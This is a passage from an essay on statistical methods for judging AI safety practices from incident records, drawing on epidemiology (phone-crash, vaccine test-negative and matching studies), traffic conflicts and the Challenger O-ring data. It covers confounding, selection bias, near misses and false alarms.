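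This figure is too high, because some people weren't driving during the comparison period and so could not have crashed. In a pilot survey, 35% had not driven then. Redelmeier and Tibshirani therefore divided by about 1.5, which gave their main result, a risk 4.3 times as high during phone use (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 6.5). Among 72 drivers who were confident they had driven in both periods, the estimate was 7.0, with a much wider interval (3.7 to 15.5). Hands-free phones appeared no safer than hand-held ones.

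Redelmeier and Tibshirani needed accurate collision times because a driver who called for help after a crash could appear to have been on the phone before it. When sources disagreed about the time, they used the earliest. The phone companies supplied 100 days of records per driver without knowing which day the collision happened.

A similar study could compare the hour before an AI agent did harm with the same hour on previous days in the same deployment. It would suit factors that come and go, such as a monitoring outage or a temporary grant of extra permissions. It couldn't test a safeguard that is always on, because the safeguard would be present in both periods. The analyst would also have to check that the agent was working during the earlier hours, just as Redelmeier and Tibshirani had to ask whether people had been driving.

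Temporary conditions can still distort the comparison if they affect both the suspected cause and the risk of an incident. Redelmeier and Tibshirani acknowledge that stress might make people both phone more and drive worse. In an AI deployment, an urgent deadline might lead staff to switch off a check and give the agent harder work.

### When risky deployments get more monitoring

Most practices that an AI review would want to test are long-lasting, so the analyst has to compare different deployments. Organisations don't assign safeguards at random, and they tend to monitor most closely where they expect trouble. Here is an invented set of 10,000 deployments in which monitoring halves the risk of harm.

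| | Monitored | Unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk deployments | 32 harms in 800 (4%) | 16 harms in 200 (8%) |
| Low-risk deployments | 2 harms in 1,000 (0.2%) | 32 harms in 8,000 (0.4%) |
| All deployments | 34 harms in 1,800 (1.9%) | 48 harms in 8,200 (0.6%) |

In both the high-risk and low-risk groups, monitored deployments do half as much harm as unmonitored ones. In the bottom row, they do about 3.2 times as much because 44% of monitored deployments are high-risk, compared with 2.4% of unmonitored ones, so that row mostly compares risky work with safe work.

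The analyst can remove this confounding by applying each group's risks, with and without monitoring, to everyone in that group. If all 1,000 high-risk and all 9,000 low-risk deployments had monitoring, the expected harms would be 40 and 18, or 58 in total. If none had it, they would be 80 and 36, or 116 in total. The ratio is 0.5, the same as within each group.

A reviewer who looked only at the failures in the same data would have found that 48 of the 82 harmful deployments, or 59%, lacked monitoring, and would probably have recommended more of it. That advice is right, but the 59% figure doesn't support it. Unmonitored deployments make up 82% of all deployments, so they are under-represented among the failures. A reviewer who added comparison cases but ignored risk level would therefore have reached a worse conclusion, that monitoring makes harm more likely.

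Real data would be less tidy. The low-risk monitored group had only two harms, where four would be expected without monitoring, and chance could easily produce that difference. Deployments labeled "high-risk" also vary in how risky they are. If companies monitor the most dangerous of them, some confounding remains within the group. Wacholder and colleagues note more generally that adjusting for a stand-in for the real cause doesn't remove all of the bias.

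### Matching

Reviewers often try to choose comparison cases that resemble the incidents instead of adjusting afterwards. Suppose that for each of the 82 harmful deployments, a reviewer picks one harmless deployment at the same risk level. That gives 48 high-risk comparison cases, about 39 of them monitored, and 34 low-risk ones, about 4 of them monitored. When the risk levels are pooled, 34 of the 82 harmful deployments and 43 of the 82 comparison cases had monitoring, for an odds ratio of about 0.65. Monitoring now correctly looks protective, but this ratio understates its effect. The reviewer gets an odds ratio close to 0.5 only by comparing deployments within each risk level and then combining the results.

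The pooled figure is off because matching makes the comparison cases resemble the incidents in monitoring as well as in risk. Matching can even create a distortion where none existed. In an invented example that Breslow adapts from a textbook, a factor multiplies the disease rate by 5 in men and by 5 in women, and the crude ratio for everyone is also 5. Ninety percent of the men's time at risk is with the factor and 10% of the women's. When researchers match comparison cases to cases by sex, the numbers come out like this:

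| | Men with the factor | Men without | Women with the factor | Women without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 450 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Comparison cases | 414 | 46 | 14 | 126 |

The odds ratio is 5 among both the men and the women, but it is 2 if the researchers ignore the matching and pool everyone. For one-to-one pairs, the right analysis counts only the pairs in which one member has the factor and the other doesn't, just as the phone study counted only the drivers who had used the phone on only one of the two days.

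Overmatching, or matching on the wrong thing, does damage that no analysis can repair. The most serious kind is matching on a step between the factor and the outcome. Breslow's example is a study of whether blood-pressure drugs prevent heart attacks. If researchers match patients on blood pressure measured after treatment began, they remove the difference the drugs are supposed to make. An AI incident review would make the same mistake if it studied whether independent testing prevents incidents and matched deployments on how many known faults remained at release, because much of the purpose of testing is to find faults so that developers can fix them.

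A milder kind is matching on something that is correlated with the factor but has no effect on harm. Wacholder and colleagues mention matching on yellow fingers in a study of smoking and lung cancer. Nearly everyone in a matched set would be a smoker or nearly everyone a non-smoker, which leaves little to compare. Matching AI deployments by company could have this effect if each company monitors either all of its deployments or none. Matching by company might still be worthwhile if companies differ greatly in other ways that affect harm, but the study will need many more incidents.

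Matching also rules out learning about the matched feature, so a study that matches on the underlying model can't straightforwardly show whether one model is more dangerous than another. The gains in efficiency from matching are often modest. In the most heavily confounded scenario that Breslow considers, researchers who adjust in the analysis but don't match lose at most 26% in efficiency. For most disease studies, Breslow advises balancing the groups roughly on sex and broad age bands. For AI incidents, the equivalents might be date, type of task and a coarse risk level.

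### When a safeguard makes harm easier to find

Everything so far assumes that harmful deployments are equally likely to enter the data whether or not they had the safeguard. Monitoring breaks this assumption because it is partly meant to detect harm. A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, shows the problem.

```
Monitoring ────────────→ Harm
     │                     │
     └──→ Entry into   ←───┘
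            the data
```

The top arrow is the effect the reviewer wants to measure. The lower arrows show that monitoring and harm both affect whether a deployment gets into the data. A reviewer who looks only at recorded deployments sees the top arrow mixed with the effect of the lower ones, which is called selection bias. Berkson gave the classic example: two diseases that are unrelated in the general population can appear related among hospital inpatients, because each affects who is admitted.

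The size of the distortion follows from the two-by-two table. Each cell of the observed table equals the true cell times the chance that a deployment in that cell gets recorded. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, prove the resulting formula, which was already well known:

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (*s*₁₁ × *s*₀₀) / (*s*₁₀ × *s*₀₁)

Here *s* is the chance that a deployment enters the data. The first digit of the subscript is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the safeguard was present and 0 if not. For example, *s*₁₀ is the chance that a harmful deployment without the safeguard enters the data.

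If selection depends only on harm, then *s*₁₁ equals *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ equals *s*₀₀, so the extra term is 1. Reviewers can therefore take every incident and only 1% of the rest. The term is also 1 if selection depends only on the safeguard, or if the safeguard multiplies the chance of selection by the same amount for harmful and harmless deployments.

Suppose monitoring halves the number of harmful deployments, from 200 in 10,000 to 100 in 10,000. Monitored companies discover and record 90% of their harmful deployments, and unmonitored companies 30%, so the reviewer sees 90 harmful deployments with monitoring and 60 without. If harmless deployments enter the data at the same rate in both groups, the difference in recording multiplies the odds ratio by 0.9/0.3, or 3. The odds ratio rises from about 0.5 to about 1.5, and monitoring appears to increase the odds of harm by about half. In this example,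 monitoring will appear harmful whenever it more than doubles the chance that harm is recorded.

Selection can just as easily make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose monitoring has no effect and every harm gets recorded, but companies with monitoring share 4% of their uneventful logs while others share 1%. Selection then multiplies the true odds ratio of 1 by (1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.04), or 0.25, so monitoring would seem to cut the odds of harm by three quarters.

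Sometimes analysts can work out the direction of the bias without any of these numbers. Jiang and Ding show that if the factor and the outcome both make selection more likely, and don't reinforce each other's effect on selection, the observed odds ratio is no larger than the true one. They apply this to a study of sudden infant death in which mothers' reported antibiotic use had an odds ratio of 1.42, so the true odds ratio is at least 1.42 if those conditions hold. The rule doesn't apply to monitoring, because monitoring mainly raises the chance of recording deployments that did harm. Monitoring and harm therefore reinforce each other's effect on selection, and the observed odds ratio is too high.

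The reviewer could instead try a range of values for the extra term and divide the observed odds ratio and its confidence limits by each. Jiang and Ding attribute this approach to Greenland. An observed odds ratio of 1.5 becomes 0.75 if monitoring doubles the chance of recording harm, and 0.5 if monitoring triples it. Auditing a random sample of unmonitored deployments for unnoticed harms would narrow the range. The reviewer could also count only harms that would be noticed even without monitoring, such as a deleted production database, though the result might not apply to subtler harms like leaked data.

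### Errors in the records

Deployments that enter the data may still be mislabeled. When harm is rare, missing some real harms distorts the comparison less than counting harms that never happened. Suppose there are 50 harms among 10,000 monitored deployments and 100 among 10,000 unmonitored ones. If reviewers miss half the harms in each group, they count 25 and 50, and monitoring still appears to halve the risk. If they catch every harm but also label 1% of the harmless deployments as harmful, they count about 150 and 199. Monitoring then appears to reduce the risk by only a quarter, because most of the harms counted in the monitored group never happened. Reviewers should therefore confirm each case carefully, even if they lose some doubtful ones.

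The effect of errors in recording the factor on the odds ratio depends on whether the error rate is the same in both groups. Wacholder and colleagues imagine 1,000 cases, of whom 800 had the factor, and 1,000 comparison cases, of whom 400 did. The true odds ratio is 6. If the records are wrong about the factor for 20% of people in both groups, the odds ratio falls to 2.7. If they are wrong for 20% of the cases and none of the comparison cases, it falls to 3.2.

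In that example, equally bad records give a worse answer than unequal ones. Wacholder and colleagues still recommend equal accuracy, because unequal accuracy can produce an association where none exists. Hindsight can do this when reviewers know the outcome, and so can uneven searching. Suppose half of all deployments use a shortcut that has no effect on harm. If investigators find 90% of its uses in the incident files but only 50% in the uneventful files, which they skim, the odds ratio is about 2.5. Medical researchers face the same problem in interviews, since patients may search their memories for a possible cause while healthy people have no reason to. The best protection is to use only records made before the outcome and to search them the same way for both groups, as the phone study did with billing records.

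### How much error would overturn a result

Reviewers usually won't know how much confounding or missing data remains, but they can calculate how much it would take to change their conclusion. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose two tools for this calculation in research on AI incident databases. They also call for denominators, because neither tool supplies them.

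Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski, give the range of results that would be possible if the missing outcomes could be anything. Suppose a study of 1,000 monitored and 1,000 unmonitored deployments finds 20 harms in the first group and 50 in the second, but the outcomes of 100 deployments in each group are unknown. The monitored risk is 2% if none of the 100 monitored deployments with unknown outcomes did harm, and 12% if all of them did. The unmonitored risk is likewise between 5% and 15%. Monitoring might therefore lower the risk by as much as 13 percentage points or raise it by as much as 7. When harms are rare, even a small share of unknown outcomes can make it impossible to tell whether monitoring lowers or raises the risk. If only 10 outcomes were missing in each group, the ranges would be 2% to 3% and 5% to 6%, and monitored deployments would have the lower risk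 whatever the missing outcomes were.

Those bounds account for missing outcomes but not for confounding. Bounds on the causal effect are far wider, because nobody observes what a monitored deployment would have done without monitoring. In the 10,000 deployments above, monitoring everyone instead of no one could have any effect from 18 percentage points less harm to 82 points more, if the analyst assumes nothing about why some had monitoring. Analysts have to add assumptions to learn anything useful, and the bounds show how much of the conclusion depends on them. Most work on causal bounds has assumed simple random samples. *Causal bounds for outcome-dependent sampling in observational studies* (2020) derives bounds for data in which selection depends on the outcome, as in a case-control study.

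The E-value concerns a confounder that nobody measured. For an observed risk ratio *RR* above 1, it is:

*RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

A confounder could explain away the whole association only if it were linked to both the factor and the outcome by risk ratios at least this large. (For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse, so a halving counts as 2 and has an E-value of 3.4.)

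In the monitoring example, the misleading pooled ratio of 3.2 has an E-value of about 5.9. Confounding by risk level easily exceeds that value, since monitored deployments were 18 times as likely as unmonitored ones to be high-risk, and unmonitored high-risk deployments did 20 times as much harm as unmonitored low-risk ones. Confounders this strong may be common in AI, because an agent that can move money can do far more harm than a chatbot that recommends films. The same E-value would be more reassuring in a study that had already compared similar deployments.

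The E-value is about 8.1 for the phone study's relative risk of 4.3, and 5.4 for the lower end of the confidence interval. Stress would have to be very strongly related to both phone calls and collisions to account for the result. That seems unlikely, especially because the comparison already controlled for each driver's lasting traits.

The E-value doesn't cover selection bias. *Bounding bias due to selection* (2018) gives a similar bound for selection bias, which requires no assumptions about how many unmeasured variables there are. It also gives a one-number summary, which requires some further assumptions. To use any of these figures, the reviewer still has to judge how strong the hidden causes could plausibly be, and for AI deployments there is little past research to base that judgement on.

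## What near misses, false alarms and uneventful deployments each show

Some practices prevent dangerous events, and others limit the damage when they occur. A deployment that ended without harm may have had no dangerous event, or it may have had one that a safeguard or luck stopped before it caused harm. Reviewers will see different effects of a practice depending on which of these two kinds of deployment they compare with the incidents.

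### Two ways to prevent harm

Harm usually follows a hazardous malfunction, such as an agent issuing a command that would delete the wrong database. The probability of harm is then a product:

P(harm) = P(malfunction) × P(harm given a malfunction)

Reviewing an agent's instructions before release might make malfunctions rarer. A stop mechanism that holds irreversible commands for approval doesn't make the agent less likely to issue a bad one, but it makes a bad one less likely to take effect. (The formula leaves out harms that need no malfunction, as when a fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool that works exactly as designed.)

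Vaccine researchers use the same split. In *Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources*, Yu and Jewell (2025) write a vaccine's overall relative risk as the relative risk of infection times the relative risk that an infection becomes serious. By the same rule, a practice that halves both the number of malfunctions and the share that do harm leaves a quarter as many harmful malfunctions.

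Traffic engineers' version of a near miss is a conflict, in which road users come so close that they risk colliding if nobody changes course. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, describe a formula that Hauer proposed in 1982, in which the expected number of crashes equals the number of conflicts times the crash-to-conflict ratio. The formula predicts crashes well only if researchers can estimate that ratio precisely and it stays stable across places and times. AI near misses have the same limitation. A company that halves its malfunctions can expect to halve its harms only if the share of malfunctions that end in harm stays the same, and stop mechanisms are meant to change that share.

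Srivastava and Sah apply the split to AI and add a term for the severity of the harm. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after releasing software with a configuration error. They put the most the firm could have lost at $500 million and the probability that a failure would cause harm at 0.9, then solve for the probability of failure, getting 0.98 per release. That can't be how often releases fail, because the calculation treats the loss from this one release as the average loss per release. It also leaves out uneventful releases, which an analyst would have to count to estimate the chance of failure, and near misses, in which staff caught a faulty release in time. The analyst would need to count those to estimate the chance that a failure does harm.

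### The same harms, two different answers

Suppose 5,000 deployments go through a review before release and 5,000 similar ones don't. The review cuts malfunctions from 100 to 50, and in both groups 20% of malfunctions end in harm. In a separate set of 10,000 deployments, half have a stop mechanism. Each half has 100 malfunctions, but the mechanism cuts the number that end in harm from 20 to 10.

| | With review | Without review | With stop mechanism | Without stop mechanism |
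|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Near miss | 40 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Uneventful | 4,950 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 |

Each practice prevents ten harms, so nobody could distinguish the two practices using the incidents alone. Comparing the incidents with uneventful deployments doesn't help either, because the odds ratios are almost equal. The ratio is (10/20) / (4,950/4,900), or about 0.5, for the review and (10/20) / (4,900/4,900), or exactly 0.5, for the stop mechanism.

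Comparing harms with near misses does distinguish the stop mechanism from the review. The odds ratio for the stop mechanism is (10/20) / (90/80), or about 0.44. For the review it is (10/20) / (40/80), or 1, because the review reduces harms and near misses in the same proportion. An analyst who had only near misses for comparison would conclude that the review does nothing, and might recommend dropping a practice that prevents half the harm. This comparison can show that a practice helps people or systems recover from a malfunction, but it can miss the practice's effect in preventing malfunctions.

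The 0.44 slightly overstates the stop mechanism's effect because harm is common among malfunctions. Drawing the comparison cases from all malfunctions, including the harmful ones, gives the risk ratio, (10/20) / (100/100) = 0.5.

To isolate prevention, the reviewer can count near misses as cases instead of controls, so that every malfunction is a case. Comparing malfunctions with uneventful deployments gives about 0.5 for the review and 1 for the stop mechanism. With both comparisons, the reviewer can tell whether each practice works and how.

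Counts of near misses can mislead for the same reason. Deployments with the stop mechanism have 90 near misses and those without it have 80, because the mechanism turns ten harms into near misses. A manager who used near misses as a measure of danger would conclude that the mechanism made deployments more dangerous. The mechanism's log could instead overstate its benefit. If the mechanism stepped in all 90 times, the log would show 90 "saves", but 80 of those malfunctions would have ended without harm anyway.

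### When the remaining malfunctions are worse

The example assumes that the review prevents every kind of malfunction equally often. A real review would probably prevent a larger share of the obvious ones. Suppose that of the 100 malfunctions without review, 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. Obvious ones end in harm 10% of the time and subtle ones 60% of the time, which gives 8 and 12 harms, or 20 in all. Suppose also that the review prevents 50 of the obvious malfunctions and none of the subtle ones.

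| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Simple malfunctions | 30 (3 harms) | 80 (8 harms) |
| Subtle malfunctions | 20 (12 harms) | 20 (12 harms) |
| All malfunctions | 50 (15 harms) | 100 (20 harms) |

The review prevents five harms and makes no malfunction more dangerous. Yet 30% of malfunctions end in harm with the review, compared with 20% without it, and the odds ratio for harm, using near misses as the comparison group, is (15/20) / (35/80), or about 1.7. Someone who looked only at malfunctions would think the review made them harder to recover from.

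Epidemiologists call this conditioning on something the treatment affects. *Vaccine Effects on In-hospital COVID-19 Outcomes* (Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in studies that compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people already in hospital with COVID-19. If vaccination never puts anyone in hospital, every vaccinated patient there would have been admitted even without the vaccine. The unvaccinated patients include many whom the vaccine would have kept out of hospital, and those people may well have been healthier to begin with.

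Gonçalves and colleagues estimate how much this could matter, using death rates from an American study in which 10.3% of vaccinated patients and 12.8% of unvaccinated patients died. They assume that vaccination prevents 90% of admissions. If the unvaccinated patients whom a vaccine would have kept out of hospital were just as likely to die as the rest, vaccination cut deaths by 19.5% among people who would have been admitted regardless. If the rest had five times the odds of dying, the reduction was 71.6%. Hospital records can't settle which assumption is closer, because nobody can identify the unvaccinated patients whom a vaccine would have kept out.

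An AI reviewer would be in the same position. In the example above, the odds of harm without review are about 3.9 times as high for the malfunctions that the review can't prevent as for the ones it does prevent. A reviewer who knew that figure could correct the result and find that the review has no effect on how the remaining malfunctions turn out. But the records don't include the figure, so the reviewer would have to try a range of values. Recording the type of each malfunction would help, because the comparison is fair when it is made only among simple malfunctions or only among subtle ones.

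Some records exist only because a malfunction occurred, and the bias this creates is easy to overlook. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) points out that police data contain only encounters that led to a stop. If a driver's race influences who gets stopped, comparing rates of violence among recorded stops gives a biased estimate of the effect of race. A company that saves logs only when an agent crashes or trips a safeguard has the same kind of data.

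### Which near misses to count

Support for collecting AI near misses is growing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy channels for reporting them and routines for turning the reports into new tests and operating guidance. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on AI-run laboratories, gives the usual reason, that near misses "share causal factors with actual incidents". The claim is plausible for the causes of a malfunction, and researchers have tested it in spaceflight, surgery, aviation and driving. But near misses and incidents can't share every causal factor, since something made the near miss end differently.

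Reviewers need to record what stopped each near miss from causing harm. A 2026 opinion piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes a British example. In July 2026 the High Court noted that two non-existent legal authorities had appeared in submissions made for the Crown Prosecution Service in an extradition case. The service said that generative AI may have been the immediate source. The false authorities had passed from one document to another and gone unnoticed at an earlier stage of the case, though they did not affect the outcome. The service then checked 78 other cases that the same lawyer had handled, which could show whether the lawyer had repeated the error. The service would also have to look at other lawyers who work the same way to learn whether its checks reliably catch invented authorities.

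Patchy recording can distort the comparison as much as choosing the wrong group. Sidhu and colleagues report that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance. Suppose a stop mechanism logs all 90 near misses in its deployments, while the deployments without it record only 40 of their 80. The odds ratio then falls from 0.44 to (10/20) / (90/40), or 0.22, which makes the mechanism look twice as effective as it is.

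Near misses also vary in how close they came to harm. Davis and colleagues propose a scale for traffic that rates a situation's severity by the smallest evasive action that would have prevented a crash. Some situations need only gentle braking, others need an emergency stop, and in a few nothing would work. Crashes can happen at any level of the scale, depending on what drivers do. Someone reviewing AI incidents could similarly grade malfunctions by the least demanding check that would have stopped them. Anyone who glanced at a command to delete an entire customer database might notice the problem, while finding one wrong figure in a long report might take a line-by-line comparison with the source. If reviewers count both kinds together, a change in their proportions could look like a change in how well people recover from malfunctions.

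To classify an event as a near miss, analysts must judge what would have happened otherwise. This is usually easier when an agent tried to delete a live database than when a chatbot gave bad advice to someone who ignored it.

### False alarms and the test-negative design

False alarms go through the same detection step as real dangers that set off an alarm, so they are useful comparison cases when some deployments detect problems much better than others.

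Vaccine researchers use the test-negative design for this situation. People who get flu vaccines may also be quicker to see a doctor, so clinics may diagnose more of their infections. Researchers therefore enrol people who come to a clinic with flu symptoms and test all of them. Those who test positive are the cases, and those whose symptoms have another cause are the comparison cases. As *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains, researchers estimate the vaccine's effectiveness as 1 minus the odds ratio, after adjusting for confounders. The design is cheap because the patients are coming in anyway. Health departments have increasingly adopted it because flu vaccines change every year and need new estimates each time, according to *Theoretical Basis of the Test-Negative Study Design* (2016), and AI models change faster than flu vaccines do.

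Suppose limiting an AI agent's permissions halves dangerous actions, from 200 in 10,000 runs to 100. The companies that limit permissions also have better monitors, which flag 90% of dangerous actions, compared with 30% elsewhere. Reviewers therefore see 90 dangerous actions with limits and 60 without, so the limits appear to increase dangerous actions, as in the earlier monitoring example. Each group also has 1,000 runs in which the agent did something odd but harmless. The monitors flag these at the same 90% and 30% rates, producing 900 false alarms with limits and 300 without. The odds ratio is (90/60) / (900/300), or 0.5, which matches the true halving because the difference in detection cancels out.

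*Evaluating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness across epidemiologic designs* (Sukik, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used national data from Qatar for 2021 to check the test-negative method against a cohort study, which follows vaccinated and unvaccinated people forward in time. In the cohort for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, vaccinated people took an average of 3.1 tests a year and unvaccinated people took 1.8.

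| Estimated effectiveness against | Cohort study | Cohort study, adjusted for testing | Test-negative study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any infection | 66.2% | 78.0% | 71.0% |
| Symptomatic infection | 71.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Severe, critical or fatal illness | 96.8% | 98.0% | 96.3% |

The test-negative estimates for infection fall between the cohort estimates with and without the adjustment. For severe illness, the adjustment hardly matters, probably because people who are that ill go to a hospital whatever their testing habits. The agreement is encouraging, though it doesn't rule out an error that both designs share.

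### What the design assumes

Yu and Jewell list six assumptions behind a standard test-negative study. Each has a rough equivalent for AI alarms.

| In a vaccine study | In a study of AI alarms |
|---|---|
| The vaccine doesn't affect the other illnesses | The practice doesn't change how often harmless events set off alarms |
| Differences in care-seeking are the same for both illnesses | Differences in detection are the same for real dangers and harmless events |
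| The test is accurate | Reviewers correctly tell real dangers from false alarms |
| Researchers don't exclude people who test positive at another time | Reviewers keep false alarms from deployments that also had a real incident |
| The vaccine works equally well in people who don't seek care | The practice works equally well in deployments without good detection |
| Researchers recruit comparison patients only while the disease is circulating | Reviewers use false alarms only from periods when the danger could occur |

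Reviewers need the assumption about deployments without good detection only if they want to apply the result beyond the deployments they studied.

Many safeguards produce alarms themselves, so the assumption most likely to fail for AI is that the practice doesn't affect false alarms. For example, a new rule that makes an agent ask for help whenever it is unsure could double the number of harmless deployments with a false alarm while having no effect on harm.

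| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 20 | 20 |
| False alarm, no harm | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Uneventful | 2,980 | 3,980 |

Comparing the harmful deployments with false alarms gives an odds ratio of (20/20) / (2,000/1,000), or 0.5, so the useless rule appears to halve the odds of harm. Comparing them with uneventful deployments gives (20/20) / (2,980/3,980), or about 1.3, so the same rule appears to make harm more likely. Excluding deployments with false alarms removed 2,000 from the group with the rule and only 1,000 from the group without it. Only a sample from all 4,980 harmless deployments in each group, whether or not they had alarms, gives the correct odds ratio of 1.

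Comparing incidents with false alarms can also hide a real benefit. Better training might halve both an agent's dangerous actions and its harmless oddities, and the odds ratio would then be 1, as if the training had no effect. Even the permissions example is open to doubt, since an agent with fewer permissions may run into more refusals and set off more alarms. Before using false alarms as a comparison, reviewers should check whether the practice changes the number of false alarms per run in deployments with equally good monitoring.

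The events also need to be selected for the study in the same way. *Revisiting assumptions in test-negative studies for estimating vaccine effectiveness* (Sullivan, Khvorov and colleagues, 2023) warns of selection bias when vaccination or infection affects who takes part, and recommends screening everyone with the same clinical definition. For AI, this would mean fixing one alarm rule and using only events that met it. Incidents reported by customers would not be compared with false alarms from an automated monitor.

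Yu and Jewell deal with a related complication in a planned Ebola vaccine study that would have tested both patients with symptoms and close contacts of confirmed cases. Results from the patients would show protection against illness serious enough to need care, while results from the contacts, most of whom felt well, would show protection against infection. The two differ if the vaccine also makes infections milder. Similarly, dangerous runs found in a random audit should be analyzed separately from runs that triggered an alarm.

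Some bias can remain even when the same rule is applied to every case. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* (2022) questions whether everyone who seeks care can be treated as one group, because some people go more readily than others. Similarly, if one company's monitor flags every unusual command and another's flags only attempted deletions, their alarms represent different degrees of danger.

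### Testing a warning sign

False alarms can also help reviewers test the warning signs that reviews often list as having come before the harm. Suppose reviewers study 50 flagged runs in which an agent did something dangerous, and find that in 45 of them it had first retried a blocked command. If the agent also did this in 40 of 50 false alarms, the sign barely separates real danger from false. It is much more useful if only 5 of the false alarms have it. Medical researchers call the share of harmless cases that lack a sign its specificity, which is 20% in the first case and 90% in the second.

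This test fails if the monitor uses the sign to raise alarms. If a monitor flags every run with a retried command, nearly all of its false alarms will contain one, whether or not retried commands are a useful warning sign. Reviewers would then need runs that the monitor didn't flag.

Analysts would also need unflagged runs before using a warning sign on ordinary traffic. Suppose 30 runs in a million are harmful, and the sign appears in 27 of those and in only 1% of the others. The sign would produce about 10,000 warnings, and only about one in 370 would be correct. That might be acceptable if each warning triggers an automatic pause of a few seconds, but not if a person has to investigate each one.

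### Uneventful deployments

Harmless deployments in general are the best comparison for a practice's total effect, because they reflect both prevention and recovery. Gonçalves and colleagues similarly note that policy decisions about vaccines often require knowing the total effect. But when a deployment has nothing on record, reviewers have to ask why.

An uneventful deployment may have done harm that nobody detected. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. A log of only what monitors detected would miss many such incidents. They also say that providers may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly, and depend on the people affected to report them. A random audit can find some of these harms.

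A deployment may also be uneventful because the system was used very little. Suppose 1,000 companies conduct small pilots of 10 runs each without a safety review, and another 1,000 conduct full deployments of 1,000 runs each after a review. Every run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, and the review makes no difference. About 95 of the full deployments will do harm at least once, but only about one of the pilots will. Comparing deployments would make the review appear to increase the chance of harm almost 100 times, even though the risk per run is the same. Reviewers should therefore draw comparison cases in proportion to the amount of use, for example by sampling runs instead of companies. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when the system has had little use. A system with a 1% chance of harm per run has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without doing any.

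The uneventful deployments that reviewers can find may be the survivors of a larger group. Denrell, a management scholar, made this argument about business in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Failed firms tend to disappear, and books and the business press concentrate on successful ones, so people who try to learn from other firms see too few failures. Risky practices can then look good even if they are unrelated to performance among all firms.

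Suppose 100 cautious firms each break even, while half of 100 bold firms make $10 million each and the other half lose $10 million each. The average profit is zero in both groups. If the losing firms close, anyone who studies the remaining 150 will find that the bold ones make $10 million each and the cautious ones make nothing. Denrell argues that the same bias makes concentrating resources look better than spreading them, and unreliable practices look better than reliable ones.

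A company that withdraws AI agents after serious incidents, and then asks what its remaining agents have in common, would leave the harmful deployments out of its analysis. The remaining agents all have clean records, including any with dangerously broad permissions, which may also be the most productive. The company would not learn how many similar agents it had to withdraw. Studying only failures has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the harmless deployments. The company can avoid its error by listing every agent in use at the time of each incident, including those it later withdrew.

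Denrell concedes in a 2004 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business that, even with failures included, noisy data and chance would make the true causes of success hard to find. Denrell also says that people describe the same behaviour as "visionary management" after a good outcome and "reckless behavior" after a bad one, which is another reason to hide the outcome from reviewers.

### Matching the group to the question

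| Question | Suitable comparison | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice reduce harm overall? | Harmful events against all deployments at risk at the time, with or without near misses and alarms, in proportion to use | Riskier deployments may adopt the practice more often, and harm may go undetected |
| Does the practice prevent malfunctions? | All malfunctions, harmful or not, against deployments without one | Deployments with weak monitoring miss more of their near misses |
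| Does the practice prevent harm once a malfunction has occurred? | Harmful malfunctions against near misses, or against all malfunctions | The practice may change which kinds of malfunction occur |
| Does the practice reduce real dangers, when some deployments detect far more than others? | Real dangers against false alarms under the same alarm rule | The practice may itself create or suppress false alarms |
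| Does a warning sign distinguish real danger from false? | Real dangers against false alarms, and against unflagged runs if the sign will be used on all traffic | The monitor may already use the sign to raise alarms |
| What do successful deployments do differently? | Deployments still running against those that failed or closed, from one list made at the start | Failed deployments may be missing from the records |

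## Comparison studies in spaceflight, surgery, aviation and driving

Researchers in other safety fields have added comparison cases to reviews of failures, and in some studies this changed the conclusion. The best-known example concerns seven space shuttle flights.

### Seven damaged flights

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of segments, and a pair of rubbery rings called O-rings sealed each joint. The forecast for launch was 31°F, just below freezing. The night before, engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, spent three hours on a conference call discussing whether the cold would keep the rings from sealing.

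*Challenger*, a teaching handout by Cherry, reprints the introduction to a 1989 risk analysis by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. They write that a seven-point plot of the earlier flights with heat damage to these O-rings played an important part in the call.

| Flight | Joint temperature at launch | O-rings damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 51-C | 53°F | 3 |
| 41-B | 57°F | 1 |
| 61-C | 58°F | 1 |
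| 41-C | 63°F | 1 |
| STS-2 | 70°F | 1 |
| 41-D | 70°F | 1 |
| 61-A | 75°F | 2 |

The coldest flight had the most damage, but the warmest had the second most, so the points form a rough U. The people on the call concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. That conclusion depended heavily on one O-ring. Cherry asks whether people would have seen the trend if flight 61-A had damaged one ring instead of two.

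All seven flights landed safely, so they were near misses. The plot left out the uneventful flights, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later added.

| | O-ring damage | No O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

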